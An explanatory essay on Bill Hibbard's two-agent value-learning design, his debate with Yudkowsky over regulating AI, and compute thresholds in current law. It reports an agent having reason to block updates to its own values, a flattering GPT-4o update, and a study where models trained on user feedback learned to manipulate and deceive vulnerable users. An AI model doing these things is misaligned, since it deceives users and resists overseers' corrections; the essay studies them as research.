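In December 2012, Hibbard presented a replacement design in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* that uses two agents. The first only learns. It observes physical objects, people, and people's conversations with many separate AI programs, and reports the most probable model of what it has seen. It picks the program q with the highest value of P(h | q) × 4^(−length of q), where h is its observations, so an extra bit of length is worth including only if it makes the observations more than four times as probable. Hibbard proved that this agent would report its model accurately and do nothing else, because its report cannot change observations it has already made. However, the programs that talk to people must already be safe and about as intelligent as humans.

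The second agent acts in the world and gets people's values from the first agent's model. Hibbard did not trust people to write down their values accurately. He pointed to machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language had beaten rules written by linguists. In his design, the second agent asks a simulated version of each person to rate possible futures from 0 to 1.

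Hibbard based the ratings on the values people have when the second agent starts work. He saw that using the values people would have in each future would repeat his error, because the agent would change people into generous raters. Instead, the simulated present-day person explores an interactive display of the future and rates it. Suppose a diner would rate better recipes 0.7 both now and later, but would rate the brain alteration 0.1 today and 1 after being altered. The agent would choose the recipes if it used today's ratings, but the alteration if it used the later ones.

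The score of a possible future is the average of f(r) over everyone on a fixed list of the people alive at the start, where r is that person's present-day rating of that future. The function f rises more steeply at low ratings than at high ones. For example, with f(r) = r(3 − r)/2, raising a person's rating from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.125 to their term, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.065. The agent then averages these scores over the possible states of the world, as in the earlier formula. The fixed list removes the incentive to create easily pleased people. The design also needs no special value for the dead, since people can rate futures in which they have died.

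Yudkowsky's own organisation, the Singularity Institute, gave this paper a $1,000 prize. Its *December 2012 Newsletter* announced the award, for the best paper on safe architectures or goals for AI at the AGI-12 conference or its track on AI impacts. MIRI's *Four Articles Added to Research Page* (2013) confirms the award and adds that Hibbard became one of the organisation's research associates during the conference.

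### Values that change

Hibbard could not prove that the second agent was safe. He argued that it would not cause human extinction, because every sane person would give that future nearly the lowest rating. This argument applies only to outcomes that the agent's model predicts correctly. He also admitted that the simulated people would see a future without living in it, and that human values do not meet the mathematical conditions for a utility function.

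Hibbard's method finds the best model by trying every program no longer than one that simply lists the observations. This computation is finite but far too large to carry out. If the listing program is 1,000 bits long, there are about 2^1001 programs to try.

Another difficulty is that people change and children are born. If the agent never updates, the values of the people alive at its launch will govern everyone who comes later. Hibbard suggested relearning the values periodically, but warned that this was risky too. An agent that judges everything by its current values has a reason to prevent the next update. This is essentially Yudkowsky's 2002 argument about deleting the reward module, and it applies much better to this design than to the original. In MIRI's interview *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard said that such an agent may remove the updates from its own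 definition.

His self-published book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), tries to solve this with "self-modeling agents", which learn to predict the value of each action. The definition of value already includes the updates, so they do not conflict with the agent's aims. The book keeps the rule that people at one time judge outcomes at another, and calls this a three-argument utility function. It adds a chapter on testing and, because safety is so hard to prove, proposes estimating the probability of failure and minimizing it.

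The design still depends on an accurate model of what billions of people value, and on treating one person's 0.6 as equal to another's. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), Hibbard called the curve that favours dissatisfied people "a hack". He also left open how people today would value futures in which their values are different. The design would rightly let smokers lose their craving for cigarettes if they wanted to, but it would also allow a treatment that made people permanently content if most of them would welcome it.

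### Systems trained on approval

Chatbots have since provided some evidence about rewarding machines for pleasing people. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, making it markedly more flattering, and began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model behaved slightly oddly, but OpenAI released the update because its other tests and a small trial with users looked good. Since the update combined several changes, the episode cannot show how much the ratings contributed.

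In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and travel booking. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad answers, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

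The study supports Hibbard's general worry more than the exact error he admitted. Its vulnerable users were easy to win over from the start, so the models only had to find them, whereas Hibbard's machine would make people easier to satisfy. In both cases, the rating comes from a person the machine has already had a chance to influence, a feature Hibbard tried to remove in 2012.

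## Whether governments should regulate the values of AI

A safe design protects people only if those who build the strongest machines use it. In *Public Education and Control*, a chapter of his book, Hibbard (2002) warned that intelligent machines might serve themselves or small groups of people instead of everyone. He thought the public could prevent this only by understanding the issues and taking control of the machines' design.

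### Who would own the strongest machines

Hibbard turned this into a criticism of the Singularity Institute in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (May 2003). He argued that the good intentions of AI researchers would make little difference, because wealthy organisations would get their best ideas. Researchers would publish the ideas, sell them or develop them for hire, or a government would seize them. The most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, not on a researcher's five-thousand-dollar desktop, and the computers' owners would decide what to reward the AIs for. He expected companies to choose profit and governments to choose political and military power.

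Hibbard thought that only a strong public movement could stop them, by pushing elected governments to regulate AI and set up an agency to monitor its development. He compared such regulation to the rules that keep companies from selling dangerous cars and household chemicals.

Hibbard was right about who would own the machines, since a few companies that spend billions on computing now have the strongest models. Yudkowsky disagreed with him about whether owners could give a machine the aims they wanted.

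### Mistakes and conflicts of interest

Yudkowsky had already rejected regulation in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), his account of how to build a friendly machine. He expected Congress to enforce whatever sounded most plausible, probably some "nonoverridable" version of Asimov's laws. He thought even correct rules would be hard to enforce, and compared them to a law requiring programmers to write modular code (code divided into self-contained parts). A programmer who doesn't understand the idea will write code that only looks modular. He thought a review board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and that it might do more harm than good by imposing its ideas on the other projects.

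He answered Hibbard's critique the day after its date. Yudkowsky (2003), in the mailing-list thread *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, wrote that few people want to destroy the world deliberately and that "the problem is people doing it by accident". His argument runs as follows:

1. Giving a machine any chosen set of values takes a very deep understanding of minds and morality.
2. Anyone who has that understanding could also give the machine values that represent all of humanity. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that such a person would settle for something as "small and mean" as profit.
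3. Anyone who lacks it will get a machine that does something they never intended. People who fight over its values are therefore "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide".
4. Rules cannot supply the missing understanding. Yudkowsky said he could write no guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood enough to have written them themselves.

The second step of the argument is the weakest. As Hibbard pointed out when discussing ownership, a researcher who knows how to build a fair machine may work for someone who wants a different kind. The argument also leaves out partial control, where a company can steer a machine well enough to profit from it but not well enough to make it safe. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter its users was a small example.

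Yudkowsky also listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's politics depended on, and said he disagreed with all of them. Hibbard answered them one by one in the same thread.

| Assumption Yudkowsky saw in Hibbard's case | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He never said "short-term". Intelligence involves understanding long-term effects. |
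| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory. | Power also depends on efficient algorithms, but powerful organisations will get hold of the essential ones. |
| No AI will improve itself rapidly or get far ahead of the rest. | He asked where this came from, since his book discusses how AIs should be trained and how they will evolve. |
| Anyone can make an AI do anything, and AI morality is easy. | He never said that building safe AI is easy. |
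| Officials can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | People expect officials to do this for nuclear power. It won't be simple, but without it AI will be unsafe. |
| Officials can understand the choices that matter, and conflicts of interest over them matter more than differences in the builders' competence. | An AI built for profit may empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory may kill many people. |

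Hibbard's nuclear comparison supports his case less than it seems to. Inspectors can judge a reactor because physicists know what makes one fail. In 2003 nobody had an equivalent theory for AI, and Yudkowsky called his own work "confessedly incomplete". But the builders lacked such a theory as much as the inspectors did, so the public had little reason to leave the decision to them.

### How fast takeoff would be

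Ben Goertzel, who ran an AI project called Novamente, suggested that the real disagreement was about speed. In a hard takeoff, a machine improves itself very quickly from modest intelligence to superintelligence. In a soft takeoff, progress is gradual enough for regulation and careful peer review to matter. Goertzel thought Hibbard was writing about soft takeoff and the Singularity Institute mostly about hard takeoff. He guessed that the takeoff would be "semi-hard" and did not find that reassuring.

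Yudkowsky's reply supports this reading. He said that the programs of powerful organisations might have major social effects, but that they were not the kind of AI he worried about if they could not rapidly improve themselves. He was willing to treat disputes over them as ordinary politics.

Hibbard answered on 26 May that he expected a very fast rise in machine intelligence eventually, but only years or decades after the first intelligent machines. He thought a superintelligent machine would need a lot of experience before it could use its intelligence well, just as people need decades to mature. He expected the public to notice the early machines, become frightened and demand action. He conceded that if the rise came too quickly for the public to react, regulation would be too late.

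Hibbard also argued that the alternatives were worse. He thought a ban would fail because people would want AI's benefits, and he put the chance of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1. He answered the objection that rules would slow only honest projects by arguing that outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, while a public project could draw on a federal budget of $2.3 trillion. He was more disturbed that some countries might not regulate AI at all, and could only hope that the world would be more cooperative by then.

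Governments have so far had more time to act than a sudden takeoff would have allowed. AI systems became widely useful in public view, and legislatures have had time to pass laws about them. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 essay, estimates that AI was making engineering work 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on other labour, computing power and data. At 1.2 times the speed, a year's progress takes ten months. This is much slower than a hard takeoff, though it does not rule one out later.

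### The law Hibbard drafted

On 26 May Yudkowsky asked Hibbard to name one specific rule, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe singularity. He said that every supporter of AI regulation had so far failed to do this. Three days later Hibbard proposed a rule, while admitting that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement.

Hibbard's proposed rule covered any machine that could perform at least N mathematical operations per second and that learned, meaning that its responses to inputs changed over time. Such a machine could have only one initial reinforcement value, human happiness, as recognised by a program trained by experts in human behaviour. Hibbard guessed that N should be about 10^15. He wanted it high enough to leave most ordinary computing unregulated, but low enough that no machine below it could be much more intelligent than people. People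 could apply for exemptions for harmless learning programs that needed more computing power.

He described two ways to enforce the rule. In the strict version, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could build such machines, and the US National Academies would review competing designs. In the looser version, outside projects could get licences, but inspectors would work inside their design teams and the designers would have to prove they complied.

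Hibbard proposed to catch illegal projects mainly through their chips, because chips come from a small number of factories. Every chip above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the limit would be built to detect when it was part of a large cluster working on a single problem, and to stop working without an inspection certificate. The government could also allow only inspected data centres to buy these chips, and police could recruit informers. Treaties would ban military use of learning machines above the limit and create inspection bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

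Hibbard listed ways the plan could fail. Goertzel's Novamente might reach human-level intelligence at 10^11 operations per second, one ten-thousandth of the limit. Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire brilliant designers to build an unsafe AI in Kazakhstan.

This was a serious answer to the challenge, since it specified a threshold, a test and a means of inspection. Its weakest part was the reward it required. Yudkowsky immediately objected that tiny mannequins would satisfy this reward, and added that if he were inclined to regulate, he would ban Hibbard's design as "invariably fatal". Hibbard replied that banning reinforcement learning would make AI safe only by eliminating intelligence.

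Hibbard's later admission of error is a strong argument against this part of the law, which would have required every powerful learning machine to use a design that he withdrew nine years later. Legislators can amend a bad law, but only if the machines built under it don't prevent them from doing so.

The rule would also have outlawed the way companies now build language models, because these models do not learn first from human happiness. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training. A model first learns from large amounts of text, and its developers measure how well it compresses the information there. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems and to be helpful, honest and harmless.

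The chip limits, the resident inspectors and the treaties do not depend on anyone knowing the right reward. Anthropic is already preparing a voluntary version of the inspectors. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), it says it plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

Even when a company gives evaluators access, the public may not learn what they see. The evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Hibbard's law would have required designers to satisfy inspectors who did not depend on the company's permission.

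### Democracy and contempt

Yudkowsky replied to the draft law by arguing that democracy creates only an illusion of infallibility. He thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. He wrote that democracy had "known bugs", which in this setting "result in predictable kills", and told Hibbard that the draft had just demonstrated one.

Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute. In a note added to his critique, he accused the institute of "contempt for the democratic process, based on contempt for the general public". This reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He thought movements that claim to serve humanity while despising ordinary people always cause misery once they have power.

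The charge is partly unfair. Yudkowsky's complaint was about overconfidence, and in 2001 he had been just as dismissive of review boards of eminent scientists. He also wanted a machine whose values represented all of humanity. But he offered the public no way to check whether a project was doing that, or to stop it if it wasn't. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (May 2006), Hibbard asked how anyone would enforce a friendly design without government, unless the institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react.

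By then the institute had a newer theory, Collective Volition, in which a very powerful program would predict what humanity as a whole would want and act on that. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) objected that the prediction might never settle on one answer, and that the theory's followers, who were supposed to ignore politics, could not stop Google or the US Defense Department from building something else first.

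### Hibbard's limit and present law

Hibbard's limit of 10^15 operations per second was generous for its time. In March 2001, Yudkowsky had put a single chip at about a billion operations per second, so reaching the limit would have taken a million chips. Japan's Earth Simulator, the supercomputer Hibbard used to illustrate a likely AI project, ran at 4 × 10^13, a twenty-fifth of the limit. Today a single chip can exceed it. Nvidia rates its B200, a common data-centre chip, at more than 2 × 10^15 operations per second on the 16-bit numbers often used in AI. Hibbard also thought 10^12 would be plenty for a chip on open sale, but a PlayStation 5 runs at about ten times that.

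Present laws count something else, the total number of operations used to train a model. Two thresholds in force in late 2026 are:

- **10^25 operations** in the European Union's AI Act. Above this, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk.
- **10^26 operations** in California's SB 53. Large developers of models above this level must publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

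A limit on speed applies to a machine, while a limit on total computation applies to a model, however fast the machines that trained it. A machine running at 10^15 operations per second performs about 3 × 10^22 operations in a year, so it would need about 3,200 years to reach California's threshold and 320 to reach Europe's. Ten thousand such machines working together would reach California's in about four months.

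Hibbard's rule would therefore cover a single modern chip running a small learning program, while the present laws cover only models that took thousands of chip-years to train, or hundreds at the European threshold. A limit on computing speed is easier to check before training starts because an inspector can look at the hardware, whereas checking total computation requires knowing what the hardware did and for how long.

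Neither kind of limit measures what a model can do. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that he credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress and warned that the 10^26 threshold could miss capable models. That risk is a milder form of Hibbard's Novamente problem. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25.

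No law prescribes what developers must reward an AI for. China's 2023 rules for generative AI come closest by requiring services to uphold "core socialist values", but they govern what a service produces and leave the training reward to the developer. They also show a risk in Hibbard's plan, because a government that can set a machine's values may choose ones that protect the government.

### Where each man's view went

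Hibbard continued to call for regulation. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005), he wanted safeguards like those for nuclear weapons, and suggested using AIs that followed the rules to find those that did not. In *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (2006), he complained that a conference on the subject had no speaker in favour of regulation, and again rejected a total ban because the technology could greatly improve people's lives.

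Hibbard's later policy writing puts more weight on openness. He lists among his work a 2008 paper on open-source AI, a 2016 petition for transparent AI and a 2020 proposal for rules on how people use information-processing equipment. In 2023 *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* turned down his article arguing that AI on the internet should be transparent. He still worried about AI's owners, and wrote in 2016 that he had long thought the social and political dangers of AI more serious than the technical ones.

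Yudkowsky's position on government changed much more. In 2001 he called stopping AI "implausible to the point of impossibility". He argued that a ban would give the lead to countries and groups that ignored it, and that chips would keep improving until a lone hacker could build an AI. In his *TIME* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (March 2023), he called on governments to shut down all large computer clusters used for AI and cap the computing power anyone may use for training. DatacenterDynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike* (2023) took its headline from his article and quoted his demand that the halt be "indefinite and worldwide".

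This plan keeps some of Yudkowsky's older reasoning. In 2001 he wrote that more computing power reduces the skill needed to build AI but not the skill needed to make it friendly, which is a reason to limit computing power if that is possible. The plan also requires officials only to find and count chips, as in the part of Hibbard's draft that did not depend on happiness. They would not have to judge a machine's values, which Yudkowsky had always said they could not do.

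In 2003 Hibbard complained that SL4 members resisted regulation when they discussed testimony before Congressman Brad Sherman's committee. In January 2026 Sherman held up in Congress a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, subtitled *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026).

More efficient training is a problem for a halt as well as for the present thresholds. After McCandlish's statement, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worried that it was bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring large clusters. Another user replied that the strongest Claude models may still have used more than 10^26 operations. Yudkowsky's article had allowed for better algorithms by proposing to lower the cap over the years, but each reduction would mean monitoring more people. A four-month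 training run of 10^24 operations would need only about 100 chips, each running at 10^15 operations per second, and inspectors would have to watch everyone who could get that many.
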